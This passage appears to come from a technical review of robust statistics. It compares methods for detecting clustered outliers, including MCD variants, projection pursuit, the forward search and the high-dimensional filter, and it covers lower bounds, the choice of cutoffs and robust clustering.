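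No program can try every direction. The usual program draws p points at random, where p is the number of variables, fits a hyperplane through them and projects the data onto the direction perpendicular to that hyperplane. Peña and Prieto (2007), in *Combining Random and Specific Directions for Outlier Detection and Robust Estimation*, point out that this direction is most useful when all p points are good or all are bad. With twenty variables and 30 per cent outliers, that happens about once in 1,250 draws.

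They raise the odds of a useful draw by first drawing two points, projecting all the data onto the line through them, and dividing the line into intervals with equal numbers of points. They then draw the p points from a single interval. Members of a cluster tend to fall into the same interval, so the chance of a useful draw from one of the two end intervals rises to about 6 per cent for shift outliers and 79 per cent for a tight cluster.

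Peña and Prieto also choose some directions deliberately, using kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. It equals 3 for normal data. When the data are projected towards a distant cluster that makes up a share α of them, it is approximately

1/(α(1 − α)) − 3

The kurtosis of the projection is 8.1 at 10 per cent contamination, because the cluster forms a long tail, and 1.8 at 30 per cent, because the projection has two peaks. Searching for the directions with the highest and lowest kurtosis can therefore reveal the cluster without any random draws.

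The method fails to detect shift outliers at 21.1 per cent contamination, where the formula gives a kurtosis of 3. (Peña and Prieto put this point at 28.9 per cent, which does not agree with the formula.) It still detects tight clusters at 21.1 per cent because, unlike shift outliers, they raise the kurtosis in all the other directions, which leaves the direction of the cluster with the lowest kurtosis.

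Their simulation used 100 samples in each setting. The table shows how often each method found all the outliers among 200 points in twenty dimensions, with the cluster about 45 standard deviations away. "Combined" means random directions from intervals plus one direction of highest kurtosis and one of lowest.

| Outliers | FAST-MCD | Stahel–Donoho | Kurtosis | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, tight | 0 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
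| 20%, shift | 100 | 100 | 0 | 99 |
| 30%, tight | 0 | 33 | 89 | 100 |
| 30%, shift | 0 | 39 | 1 | 49 |
| 40%, tight | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 40%, shift | 0 | 0 | 60 | 45 |

FAST-MCD's failure with 30 per cent shift outliers looks like a failure of the search, because at this distance a clean subset has a smaller determinant than a contaminated one in a large sample. The kurtosis method succeeded only once in the same row, which is harder to explain because the formula gives a kurtosis well below 3. With only 200 points in twenty dimensions, a search over all directions probably finds some that look just as extreme by chance.

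The combined method was also fast. For 100 datasets of 300 points in twenty dimensions it took 17 seconds, compared with 731 for FAST-MCD.

### Adding points one at a time

The forward search uses a sequence of growing subsets instead of the single subset used by the MCD. Riani, Atkinson and Cerioli (2009), in *Finding an unknown number of multivariate outliers*, start with a small group of points that are not outlying in any plot of two variables. At each stage they compute the mean and covariance of the m points in the group, use them to measure the distances of all n points, and take the m + 1 nearest as the next group. They also record the distance of the nearest point outside the current group. This distance changes smoothly while there are good points outside the group, but it jumps when only outliers remain.

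A cluster makes the distances peak and then fall. Once one of its members joins the group, the estimates shift towards the cluster and the next member looks less remote. By the end of the search the distances may look normal again, so an analyst who checks only the last few steps can miss the cluster.

Riani and colleagues apply the method to six measurements on each of 100 forged Swiss banknotes. The distance peaks at m = 85, and the other 15 notes form a loose cluster that may be the work of a second forger. To tell a real peak from chance, their procedure compares each distance with its distribution in clean normal samples. In the central part of the search, it counts a peak as real only if three consecutive distances exceed the 99.99 per cent level or one exceeds the 99.999 per cent level. It then repeats the test on the first m points as m grows, to find where the outliers begin.

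In simulations with 200 points, five variables and 30 per cent shift outliers, the forward search found a growing share of the outliers once the shift exceeded 1.5 standard deviations in each variable (a total distance of 3.4). The kurtosis method and ordinary distances found almost none of them at any shift plotted, up to 2.5 per variable, and two tests based on the MCD did little better. The outliers were much closer to the rest of the data than in Peña and Prieto's study, where the kurtosis method did well in many settings.

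### Rocke and Woodruff's hybrid method

Rocke and Woodruff obtained their results for one and several clusters with a hybrid search method that combines three estimators. The method deletes exact duplicates, shuffles the data and divides them into cells of about 5p points. Within each cell, it searches for the MCD by swapping one point in the subset for one outside whenever that lowers the determinant. It then returns to the full dataset, grows a subset from the p + 1 points nearest to the cell's estimate, and uses the result to start an M-estimator. The final estimate is the one with the smallest determinant across all cells.

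The data are divided into cells because the number of subsets grows exponentially with the sample size, so more data could otherwise make the search less successful. With the division, the predicted success rate for 30 per cent shift outliers in twenty dimensions rose from 46 per cent with 200 points to 62 per cent with 400 and 85 per cent with 800, when computing time was increased in proportion.

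More data did not fully offset more dimensions. At 30 per cent contamination, the predicted success rate was 94 per cent for 200 points in ten dimensions and 85 per cent for 800 points in twenty, but only 3 per cent for 3,200 points in forty. With 800 points in twenty dimensions, raising contamination from 30 to 35 per cent cut the predicted rate from 85 to 15 per cent.

The hybrid method did better than random search and a forward method with random starts, but it also relies on small determinants. In Juan and Prieto's test with 10 per cent tight outliers in twenty dimensions, it succeeded in only 13 per cent of samples, even with the outliers at the farther distance.

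### Deterministic and high-dimensional versions

DetMCD, a deterministic version of the MCD, replaces the random draws with six fixed starting estimates. It standardizes each column using the median and a robust measure of spread, then estimates the covariance in six ways that limit the effect of extreme values, for example by using only ranks or only each point's direction. It then runs C-steps from each start. Repeated runs give the same answer, and six starts take less time than hundreds, which is why *RobPy* (2024), a Python package, offers DetMCD alongside FAST-MCD. However, DetMCD is only approximately affine equivariant.

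Hubert and colleagues describe DetMCD as less sensitive than FAST-MCD to outliers concentrated near one point. But *Fast robust location and scatter estimation* (2023) found that DetMCD performed poorly with such outliers in the paper's moderate- and high-dimensional settings, even at 10 per cent contamination. DetMCD also had larger errors than two depth-based methods when clusters made up 40 per cent of the data.

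The better of these depth-based methods ranks the points by Stahel–Donoho outlyingness and keeps the h least outlying. It does not minimise a determinant, so tight clusters cannot bias it in the way they bias the MCD. It stayed accurate in all the settings with 10 per cent contamination. At 40 per cent, no method in the comparison was accurate when the outliers were concentrated near one point.

With fewer than about five observations per variable, MCD estimates become very noisy, and if the subset has no more points than there are variables, every determinant is zero. The minimum regularized covariance determinant therefore minimises

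det( ρT + (1 − ρ)S )

where S is the covariance matrix of the subset, T is a fixed matrix such as the identity, and ρ sets the weight on T. The combined matrix always has a positive determinant, and a modified C-step still cannot raise it. Hubert and colleagues report good simulation results in as many as 1,000 dimensions. For good data that do not form an ellipse, *Outlier detection in non-elliptical data by kernel MRCD* (2020) develops a further extension.

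### Letting the data choose the subset size

Subset size also affects precision. With h equal to half the data and two variables, the MCD's variance estimates are 6 per cent efficient on clean normal data, so the MCD needs about seventeen times as many observations to match the precision of the ordinary covariance matrix. Discarding points beyond the cutoff and recomputing raises the efficiency to 45.5 per cent, or to 82 per cent with ten variables. Hubert and colleagues typically use h = 0.75n, which is more precise but tolerates only 25 per cent contamination.

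Li and Jin (2026), in *Data-Adaptive Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation*, choose h from the data with a rule similar to the forward search. For each h, they record the squared distance of the (h + 1)th nearest point. They select the first h at which this distance is at least as large as at every other subset size within 8 per cent of n. For the forged banknotes, the rule gives h = 85, where Riani and colleagues also found their peak.

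They tested the adaptive rule with the depth-based method on up to 2,000 points and 200 variables, with 1,000 repetitions per setting. When the outliers were distant, the rule chose on average between 87 and 90 per cent of the points at 10 per cent contamination, and almost exactly 70 per cent at 30 per cent contamination. At 30 per cent, the fixed choice of 0.75n has to include some outliers. With 200 variables and the outliers in a tight cluster, its average error in the centre was 112.7, compared with 0.264 for the adaptive rule. When the outliers lay in random directions instead, the fixed choice remained competitive because the later reweighting removed them.

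A fixed subset of about half the data did nearly as well as the adaptive rule on the tight cluster, with an error of 0.267. Adapting therefore helps mainly by improving precision when there are few or no outliers.

### Which method suits which data

In most of these comparisons, researchers tested their own method, and the design of each comparison favours some kinds of outlier. The results still agree on enough to guide the choice of estimator.

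FAST-MCD is a reasonable default when the data have up to about ten variables and at least five observations per variable, and the outliers are scattered or form several groups. Setting h to three quarters of the data is sensible when the analyst can be confident that contamination is well below 25 per cent. If whole sources can fail together, that confidence is hard to justify, and a smaller or adaptive h is safer.

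When a single source may have produced a tight cluster, the analyst should add a method that does not depend on determinants, such as Peña and Prieto's combined projections. In Rocke and Woodruff's 2001 comparison, FAST-MCD succeeded in 75 per cent of cases, the kurtosis method in 83 per cent, and at least one of the two in 90 per cent. Flagging every point that either method finds also combines their false alarms, so this works best when someone can inspect the flagged points.

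The forward search is a good choice when the good data are roughly normal and the cluster may be close to them and is of unknown size. With dozens of variables or more, the depth-based method has the best recent evidence for contamination up to about 30 per cent, and the regularized MCD is the natural choice when there are few observations. None of these methods is suitable if bad cells are scattered over most of the rows.

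Even a correct search cannot show that a cluster is bad. The robustcov software benchmark *Hard contamination scenarios* warns that without domain knowledge, a bad cluster may look just like a legitimate subpopulation. Hubert and colleagues describe a survey of 132,402 celestial objects in which ordinary distances showed nothing unusual, while robust distances separated a large group from the majority. Astronomers recognised the majority as mainly stars and the separated group as mainly galaxies.

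## Finding a cluster through the variance it adds

Robust methods that search for a clean subset or a revealing direction need exponentially more draws as the number of variables grows. In 2016, Lai, Rao and Vempala published an algorithm that estimates a mean without such a search, and *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) described another, now known as the filter. Both rely on the fact that outliers that look ordinary individually can move the mean far only if they pull in the same direction, which adds variance in that direction.

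### An example in 100 dimensions

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 points and 100 uncorrelated variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. 9,500 points are good, and 500 are shift outliers, displaced by 4 in one common direction. If that direction is spread evenly over the variables, each variable is displaced by only 0.4.

A good point typically lies √100 = 10 from the true centre, and an outlier √(100 + 16), or about 10.8. The distances of the good points have a standard deviation of about 0.7, so a typical outlier is only about one standard deviation farther out than a typical good point. Yet the outliers move the mean by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 and raise the variance in their direction to

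1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 4² = 1.76

Chance also produces directions with a variance above 1. In a clean sample of n points in d dimensions, the largest variance in any direction is about (1 + √(d/n))², which is 1.21 here. The variance in the cluster's direction is well above this.

If each outlier instead moves by 4 in its own random direction, the displacements nearly cancel.

| | Same direction | Random directions |
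|---|---|---|
| Typical distance of an outlier from the centre | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Movement of the mean | 0.2 | 0.009 |
| Variance in the most affected direction | 1.76 | 1.01 |

The scattered outliers are just as hard to identify, but they do so little harm to the mean that nobody needs to identify them.

This test compares the variance with a known standard. Standardising the data first with the data's own covariance matrix, as ordinary Mahalanobis distances do, would make the variance 1 in every direction and hide the extra variance from a cluster.

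### The filter

Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, give a version that works for data with a known covariance matrix, rescaled so that every clean variance is 1:

1. Delete points that are impossibly far from a rough centre, such as the column medians.
2. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the remaining points, and find the direction with the largest variance (the top eigenvector).
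3. If that variance is no larger than clean data could plausibly show, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the mean along that direction. Keep the εn highest scores and set the rest to zero.
5. Delete each point with a probability equal to its score divided by the highest score, then return to step 2.

Each round deletes at least the highest-scoring point, so the algorithm must end. The analyst can instead reduce the points' weights in proportion to their scores, which removes the randomness but can take as many as εn rounds. A quicker option is to draw one random cutoff between zero and the highest score and delete every point that reaches it. Diakonikolas and Kane report that this usually takes only a few rounds on real data with planted outliers.

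For normal data, a fixed cutoff also works. In the example, if all 10,000 points were clean, about 27 would lie more than 3 units from the mean along the top direction, but about 425 do. Deleting them removes 394 outliers and 31 good points. The error of the mean in that direction falls from 0.2 to 0.035, and the variance falls to 1.04, so the filter stops. The 106 remaining outliers have little effect on the mean.

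### Why it removes more bad points than good

Step 4 is essential. In the example, the scores of all 10,000 points add up to 17,600, and the good points account for 56 per cent of that because there are so many of them. Deleting points in proportion to these scores would therefore remove more good points than bad. Among the 500 highest scores, the outliers account for about 92 per cent.

The outliers would account for most of the retained score even in a less favourable case. Their scores add up to 7,720, so the 500 highest scores overall total at least that much. The 500 highest-scoring good points total only about 2,900, so good points can make up at most about 38 per cent of the retained score.

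The general proof requires the good sample to be stable. A sample is (ε, δ)-stable if deleting any fraction ε of it leaves the mean within δ of the true mean and the variance in every direction within δ²/ε of 1. Stability limits how much a few extreme good points can add to the variance. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that the outliers account for at least half of the retained score if the largest variance exceeds 1 + 8δ²/ε and both ε and δ are small enough. Each round then deletes, on average, at least as many bad points as good ones.

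An unlucky round can still delete many good points. To bound this risk, the proof tracks the total number of good points that are missing and bad points that remain. Under adaptive contamination this total starts at 2εn, because the adversary has replaced εn good points with bad ones. Since the total is never negative and its expected value never rises, the chance that it ever reaches three times its starting value is at most one third. So with probability at least two thirds, most of the good points remain when the filter finishes. Deleting points independently of one another makes the chance of failure far smaller in large samples.

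### How much error remains

When the filter stops, the remaining variance limits how far off the mean can be. A cluster centred a distance D from the mean of the good points shifts the overall mean by εD and adds a variance of λ = ε(1 − ε)D², so the shift equals √(ελ/(1 − ε)). In the example, a cluster with the same spread as the good data that keeps the variance at or below 1.21 can shift the mean by only about 0.1. Diakonikolas and Kane's general bound on the error is of order δ + √(ελ), where δ comes from the stability condition and accounts for the good points that the adversary deleted.

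The value of δ depends on the tails of the good data. The table shows the resulting orders of error at ε = 0.05. These omit constants, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

| Method and assumption | Order of error | 100 variables | 10,000 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column medians, normal data | ε√d | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| Filter, variance at most 1 in every direction | √ε | 0.22 | 0.22 |
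| Filter, known covariance and normal tails | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Tukey's median, normal data | ε | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Tukey's median has the lowest error but takes too long to compute in high dimensions. The filter's error does not grow with the number of variables, d, which no fast method had achieved before 2016. The filter needs on the order of d/ε² observations for normal data with known covariance, and about d/ε when the analyst has only a bound on the variance. These guarantees hold even under adaptive contamination.

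If only a bound on the variance is known, no method can guarantee an error in the mean of smaller order than √ε. A legitimate distribution can put 5 per cent of its points about 4.5 units from the rest, which adds about 1 to the variance and moves the mean by 0.22. An adversary can delete such a group or plant one where none existed, and nobody can tell from the data whether this has happened.

All these bounds are for small ε. When ε is near one half, a variance check protects much less. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) constructs two distributions, one of them standard normal, that an adversary can make indistinguishable. Their variances are nearly equal, but their means are 1/√(1 − 2ε) apart, or 3.2 at ε = 0.45. The reweighting method in Dalalyan and Minasyan's *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) has a breakdown point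 of one half, but its near-optimal error rate holds only up to a contamination fraction of about 0.28.

### What the analyst must know about the clean covariance

In the example, a variance of 1.76 was suspicious because the clean variance was known to be 1. An analyst who knew only that clean variances are at most 2 would have no reason to suspect it. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) analyses a filter for data whose clean variance is at most 1 in every direction but otherwise unknown. The filter stops as soon as the largest variance is 9 or less, so it would return the example's contaminated mean unchanged. This is consistent with its guarantee, which allows an error of order √ε, as the error of 0.2 is here.

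A cluster can also go undetected in a direction where the clean data vary little. Suppose the clean data have a variance of 0.24 in the cluster's direction. If outliers with the same variance make up 5 per cent of the combined data and are centred 4 units from the clean mean, they raise the total variance in that direction to exactly 1. If the variance in every other direction is also 1, a search for the direction of largest variance won't reveal the cluster.

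The remedy is to estimate the covariance robustly as well. The 2016 algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues does this for normal data by looking for excess variation in products of pairs of variables. It needs roughly d²/ε² observations instead of d/ε². For 100 variables and ε = 0.05, that is 4 million instead of 40,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Fast algorithms appear to need at least some of these extra observations. With unlimited computing time, on the order of d observations are enough to estimate every variance to within a constant factor. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) proves that statistical-query algorithms, which work only from estimated averages, need nearly d² observations or exponential time. In its hard case, the clean data have reduced variance in one hidden direction,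 and outliers on both sides bring the variance back to 1. For example, if outliers centred at +3.1 and −3.1 make up 5 per cent of the data, they can hide a clean variance of 0.5 while the covariance matrix and third moments look ordinary.

Estimating the mean has a similar barrier. *Sum-of-squares lower bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) gives evidence that, for normal data with unknown variances of at most 1, a fast algorithm needs on the order of d² observations to improve on an error of √ε.

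Even when the covariance is known, the cluster can go undetected in a small sample. The table uses standard large-sample approximations for 100 variables and the same 5 per cent cluster.

| Observations | Largest variance, clean data | Largest variance, with the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.21 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 1.99 |
| 200 | 2.91 | 2.92 |

With 200 observations, the direction of largest variance mostly reflects noise rather than the cluster. Deleting points far out along it would remove good data for no benefit.

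### Clusters that leave the variance unchanged

An adaptive adversary can hide a cluster even when the analyst knows the covariance and has plenty of data. Suppose the data are standard normal, and the adversary picks a direction, deletes the lowest 5 per cent of points along it and plants the same number at 2.31. The variance along that direction stays at 1 because the deletions remove as much variance as the planted points add, but the mean moves by 0.22.

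The median along that direction would move by only 0.13, but the analyst does not know which direction to examine. This arrangement makes the data lopsided, so third moments would reveal it. With 100 variables there are 5,050 variances and covariances to estimate, compared with 171,700 third moments and 4.4 million fourth moments. More careful arrangements match more of the clean data's moments.

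Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart use this idea to prove a limit on accuracy when the covariance is known. They construct a one-dimensional distribution that is close to a normal with a shifted mean but matches the first several moments of a standard normal. They then hide it in one direction of otherwise normal data. Almost every other projection looks normal, so finding the direction by guessing would take exponentially many attempts. They conclude that no polynomial-time statistical-query algorithm can achieve an error of smaller order than the filter's, ε√log(1/ε).

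This limit is mild in practice, since the factor √log(1/ε) is 1.7 at ε = 0.05 and 2.6 at ε = 0.001. The limit also depends on the adversary being able to delete good points. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) gives a polynomial-time algorithm with error of order ε under Huber contamination, which rules out deletions. When many directions have slightly too much variance, its filter scores points with a quadratic polynomial instead of a single projection. The barriers for unknown covariance are more serious because they can multiply the required sample size by d.

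These lower bounds are evidence about fast algorithms in general, but each is proved only for a particular family. *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026) lists the families now covered for the underlying problem of finding one non-normal direction. They include sum-of-squares methods, which solve large convex optimisation problems, and tests based on low-degree polynomials. The most recent addition, *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025), covers every test that compares a low-degree polynomial of the data with a threshold.

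The same paper also shows why such evidence should be treated with caution. If the hidden distribution matches m moments, bounds for the older families suggest that a fast test needs about d^(m/2) observations, but for some hidden distributions a threshold test succeeds with about d^(m/4). With 100 variables and eight matching moments, the bounds suggest 10⁸ observations and the threshold test uses 10⁴, ignoring constants and logarithms.

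Restricting the outliers can remove the difficulty. For shift outliers in normal data, the 2025 algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues uses variance to choose which directions to discard. It first subtracts a rough estimate of the centre. Any error in that estimate shifts all the good points in the same direction, which creates extra variation there because the good points are the majority. The algorithm can therefore discard directions with little extra variation. It gives distant outliers exponentially smaller weights because they would otherwise create extra variation in too many other directions.

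### When the contamination fraction is unknown

The filter uses ε to decide how many scores to keep, but analysts rarely know ε. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022) give a simple remedy in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*. It works with any robust estimator whose error bound is known. Let f(β) be the error bound when the analyst assumes a contamination fraction β. The bound holds whenever β is at least the true ε.

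The analyst runs the estimator for a series of values of β, each about 10 per cent smaller than the last. The method selects the smallest β whose estimate lies within f(β) + f(β′) of the estimate for every larger β′. The true fraction ε passes this test because every estimate for β ≥ ε is within f(β) of the true mean. The selected β is therefore at most ε, so its estimate lies within 2f(ε) of the estimate for ε, which is within f(ε) of the true mean. The total error is at most 3f(ε), plus a small allowance for the gaps between the values tried.

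This method requires a known error bound, which depends on some knowledge of the clean variance. Jain and colleagues show that no method works if both ε and the variance are completely unknown. For example, suppose nine tenths of the values are 0 and one tenth are 21. The data may be clean, with a mean of 2.1, or the true distribution may have all its mass at 0 and the values of 21 may be a corrupted cluster.

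Computing the estimate is much easier than stating how accurate it is. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) proves that, for one-dimensional normal data, an interval that is valid for every ε up to a fixed limit must be exponentially wider than one that uses the true ε. This holds even when the data are clean, because clean data can look like contaminated data with a different centre.

Suppose at most 5 per cent of the data are corrupted and the data look standard normal. They could be clean, or they could come from a normal distribution centred at 0.02, with 5 per cent contamination that restores the standard normal shape. The contamination can match that shape everywhere except above 2.6, where one clean observation in 200 falls. If the centre is 0.01, the mismatch begins only above 5.1, where about one clean observation in 7 million falls. Halving the uncertainty from 0.02 to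 0.01 therefore takes vastly more data.

Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, extend this result to d variables. The smallest possible diameter of a valid confidence set is of order

1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/ε)

compared with √(d/n) + ε when the analyst knows ε. On clean data, halving the first diameter means raising n/d to the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. Computing such a set is also hard. Within the statistical-query framework, reaching a diameter of order 1/√m takes a number of observations that grows like d raised to a multiple of m, or else exponentially many queries. Estimating the mean without knowing ε has no comparable cost.

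Wang, Chai and Gao (2026) find in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* that an unknown ε still makes intervals longer when outliers are assumed to be shifts. If the noise variance is also unknown, the length cannot shrink faster than n^(−1/8), so halving the length takes at least 256 times as much data.

An analyst who can justify an upper limit on ε can use the bias at that limit instead. For the median of normal data with at most 5 per cent Huber contamination, this widens the interval by about 0.07 standard deviations on each side, which is often small enough for the interval to be useful.

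## Deciding which points to delete

A robust estimator gives every point a distance from the centre of the good data, but the distances alone do not show where the good data end, so the analyst has to choose a cutoff and decide what to do with the points beyond it.

### Cutoffs and false alarms

The usual chi-squared cutoff is exact only for normal data whose true centre and covariance matrix are known. In that case, a cutoff at the 99 per cent quantile flags 1 per cent of the good points. In twenty dimensions, this cutoff is a Mahalanobis distance of 6.13.

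Robust estimates upset this calculation. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) uses the most compact part of the data, so its covariance matrix is too small. For the nearest share q of a large normal sample, the covariance matrix is the true one multiplied by

k = P(χ²ₚ₊₂ ≤ c) / q

where p is the number of variables and c is the q-quantile of the chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom. With half the data and twenty variables, k is 0.75. Programs divide by this factor, but it is only right for large samples. In a small sample, the search finds a subset that is more compact than the formula expects, and the good points left out of it look too remote.

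The chance of flagging at least one clean point grows with the number of points. With the common 97.5 per cent cutoff, a clean sample of 100 points has a 92 per cent chance of containing at least one flagged point. An analyst can keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole dataset at 1 per cent by testing each of the n points at level 0.01/n (the Bonferroni correction). This correction relies on the far tail of the distribution, where the chi-squared approximation is worst.

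Riani and colleagues applied such tests to 10,000 clean normal datasets in each setting. The table shows how often each test wrongly reported an outlier in data with ten variables, against a target of 1 per cent.

| Method | 100 points | 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| MCD, chi-squared cutoff | 88.6% | 4.7% |
| Reweighted MCD with scale correction, chi-squared cutoff | 32.3% | 1.8% |
| MCD, F cutoff | 5.3% | 1.2% |
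| Forward search | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Kurtosis method | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The F distribution has a heavier tail than the chi-squared, and this heavier tail accounts for the noise in the estimated covariance matrix. Hardin and Rocke (2004), in *Outlier detection in the multiple cluster setting using the minimum covariance determinant*, recommend the F distribution for MCD distances, with an adjustment for small samples.

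Strict cutoffs also miss more outliers. For 1,000 points in twenty dimensions, the Bonferroni correction raises the cutoff from 6.13 to 7.68. If shift outliers are centred 6 units from the true centre, the lower cutoff misses about 7 per cent of them and the higher one about 61 per cent. An analyst who only wants a good estimate of the mean should use the lower cutoff, because losing 1 per cent of the good points does little harm. The higher cutoff makes sense when each flag starts a fraud investigation.

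### A cutoff that the outliers inflate

Even with the right distribution, a large number of outliers can put the cutoff in the wrong place. Some robust methods estimate the shape of the covariance matrix but not its overall size. A common remedy is to multiply the distances by a constant so that their median equals the value expected for clean normal data (4.397 for twenty variables).

Rocke and Woodruff consider a sample of 600 good points and 400 outliers in twenty dimensions, assuming the method has found the right shape. The scaling sets the 500th smallest distance to 4.397. But if the outliers are all farther out, that distance belongs to the 500th of only 600 good points and should be 5.096. All the distances are therefore 0.86 times what they should be.

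A cutoff of 6.732 would flag one good point in 1,000 if the scale were right. Here the scale shrinks distances, so that cutoff corresponds to a true distance of 7.80, which only about five good points in a million exceed. The cutoff should be 5.801 to flag one good point in 1,000 on this scale, so the rule wrongly keeps every outlier between 5.801 and 6.732.

Rocke and Woodruff correct this with a second pass:

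1. Scale the distances by the median, or a rank close to it, and flag the points beyond a first cutoff. Simulations of clean normal samples supply this cutoff.
2. Compute the ordinary mean and covariance matrix of the unflagged points. Divide the covariance matrix by k, with q equal to the share of clean data that the first cutoff would keep.
3. Measure all the distances again with these estimates, and flag the points beyond a chi-squared quantile.

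If the first pass removes nearly all the outliers, the 600 good points determine the scale, so the analyst does not need to know how many good points there are. On clean data, the full procedure flagged close to the intended 1 per cent of points.

The first cutoff must not be too high, because the second pass has no protection against outliers that the first one misses. Suppose the 400 outliers are shift outliers centred 8 units away. If both passes aim to flag 0.1 per cent of good points, the first misses about 32 outliers. These make up 5 per cent of the remaining points and nearly triple the variance in their direction, so the second pass flags only about a quarter of the 400. If both passes aim to flag 1 per cent of good points, as Rocke and Woodruff generally did, the first misses about six outliers and the second flags nearly all 400.

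### Deleting, downweighting and trimming a fixed share

Deletion gives each point full weight or none, while downweighting reduces a point's influence gradually. Huber's weights, for example, are 1 for points within 1.5 standard deviations of the estimated centre, and 1.5 divided by the distance in standard deviations for points farther out. The table compares the two methods on normal data with one variable and 10 per cent of the points at a single value. Positions and errors are in standard deviations of the good data, and the deletion rule measures distances from the true centre.

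| Position of the outliers | Error after deleting points beyond 3 | Error with Huber's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.19 |

Deletion works better than downweighting when the outliers are clearly separated, but worse when they fall just inside the cutoff. Many robust estimators use weights that fall smoothly to zero, so borderline points have limited influence and distant points have none.

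Another gradual approach adds a "noise" component to a statistical model of the data and computes the probability that each point belongs to that component. García-Escudero, Gordaliza and colleagues, in *Robustness and Outliers*, warn that when the noise component is uniform over the region the data cover, the method withstands moderate outliers, but a single extremely remote point can make it fail.

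A third option is to delete a fixed share of the data, as some defences against poisoning do. The analyst has to guess the contamination fraction. In the next table, 10 per cent of the data are outliers at 5 standard deviations, and the analyst deletes the points farthest from the true centre.

| Share deleted | Error of the mean | Standard deviation of the remaining points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.26 | 1.48 |
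| 10% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.77 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.52 |

If the guess is too low, the error grows with the distance of the remaining outliers, and would be 2.6 if they were at 50. If it is too high, the mean stays unbiased but becomes less precise, and the remaining points understate the spread. So deleting too much is safer than deleting too little when there is only one good group.

The assumed fraction of corrupted data matters less for methods that repeatedly test whether the data still look corrupted. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) corrupted 20 per cent of the data and ran five estimators with assumed fractions from 1 to 46 per cent. Four performed almost the same across that range, and the fifth got worse only when the assumed fraction was too low. One of the four removes fewer points per round when the assumed fraction is small,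 but it runs more rounds until the data pass its corruption test.

### When the outliers may be a genuine minority

Deleting too many points is risky if the good data contain several groups. A cutoff around the majority treats patients with a rare disease, members of a small ethnic group or a new type of customer the same way as readings from a broken sensor. In the banknote data, the 15 notes that the forward search separates may be the work of a second forger, so deleting them could discard the evidence of that forger.

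Robust clustering looks for several good groups and outliers at the same time. *A Robust Method for Cluster Analysis* (Gallegos and Ritter, 2005) extends the MCD to do this. The analyst specifies the number of clusters g and the number of points r to keep. The method then selects r of the n points and divides them into g clusters to minimize the determinant of the pooled covariance matrix, which is computed from each point's deviation from its own cluster's mean. With g = 1, this is the MCD.

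The algorithm extends the C-step to several clusters. It assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre, keeps the r points with the smallest distances, and recomputes the centres and the pooled matrix. Like FAST-MCD, it needs many starts because it can end at a local minimum. Gallegos and Ritter report that the estimates depend little on r unless r is too large. They suggest trying several values of r and choosing the one whose largest distances best match the theory.

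With two or more clusters, there are datasets in which replacing two points can move one of the estimated means arbitrarily far, however many points the method trims. The two bad points are far from everything else but close together, so they form a compact cluster of their own, leaving one fewer cluster for the good points.

The estimated cluster means are much more robust when the clusters are well separated. Gallegos and Ritter prove that these means withstand as many bad points as the method trims if the clusters are far enough apart, each cluster contains more than twice as many points as are trimmed, and the sample is large enough for the number of clusters and variables.

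Their example has ten points on a line, in two clusters of five. Neighbours within a cluster are 1 apart, and the gap between the clusters is a. The method looks for two clusters and trims two points. An adversary moves two points from the middle of the right-hand cluster to a remote spot, almost on top of each other. The method can then do either of two things:

- It can trim the two bad points. The sum of squares within the clusters is then 56/3, or about 18.7.
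- It can accept the bad pair as a cluster, merge one point from the right-hand cluster into the left-hand one and trim the other two. The sum of squares is then 10 + (5/6)(a + 2)², plus a negligible amount for the bad pair.

The second sum is smaller when a is less than 1.225, and two bad points are then enough to cause breakdown. With a wider gap, breakdown takes three. The general theorem guarantees this only for gaps above 20, so it can be very conservative.

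The size of the smallest cluster also limits how many outliers a method can withstand and how many points it can safely trim. García-Escudero and colleagues point out that no clustering method can be expected to withstand more added outliers than there are points in the smallest good cluster, because a compact group of that many outliers attracts a cluster centre more strongly than the good cluster does. If the outliers replace good points, the limit is half as high. They also advise against trimming a larger share of the data than the smallest cluster of interest contains, since the method could trim the whole cluster. An analyst who trims 10 per cent as a precaution may lose a genuine group that makes up 5 per cent of the data.

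Hardin and Rocke set a separate cutoff for each cluster. After an initial robust clustering, they compute an MCD within each cluster and flag a point only if it lies beyond the F cutoff of its nearest cluster. They tested this on two good clusters plus outliers numbering a fifth as many points as the smaller cluster. At a nominal level of 1 per cent, the method wrongly flagged about 0.6 per cent of the good points and missed fewer than 2 per cent of the outliers.

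In one of these tests, the outliers formed a third cluster with the same shape and spacing as the two good ones. The method classed them as outliers because Hardin and Rocke had told it to look for two clusters. If they had asked for three, it could have accepted the same points as a third good cluster. The classification therefore depended on the assumed number of clusters.

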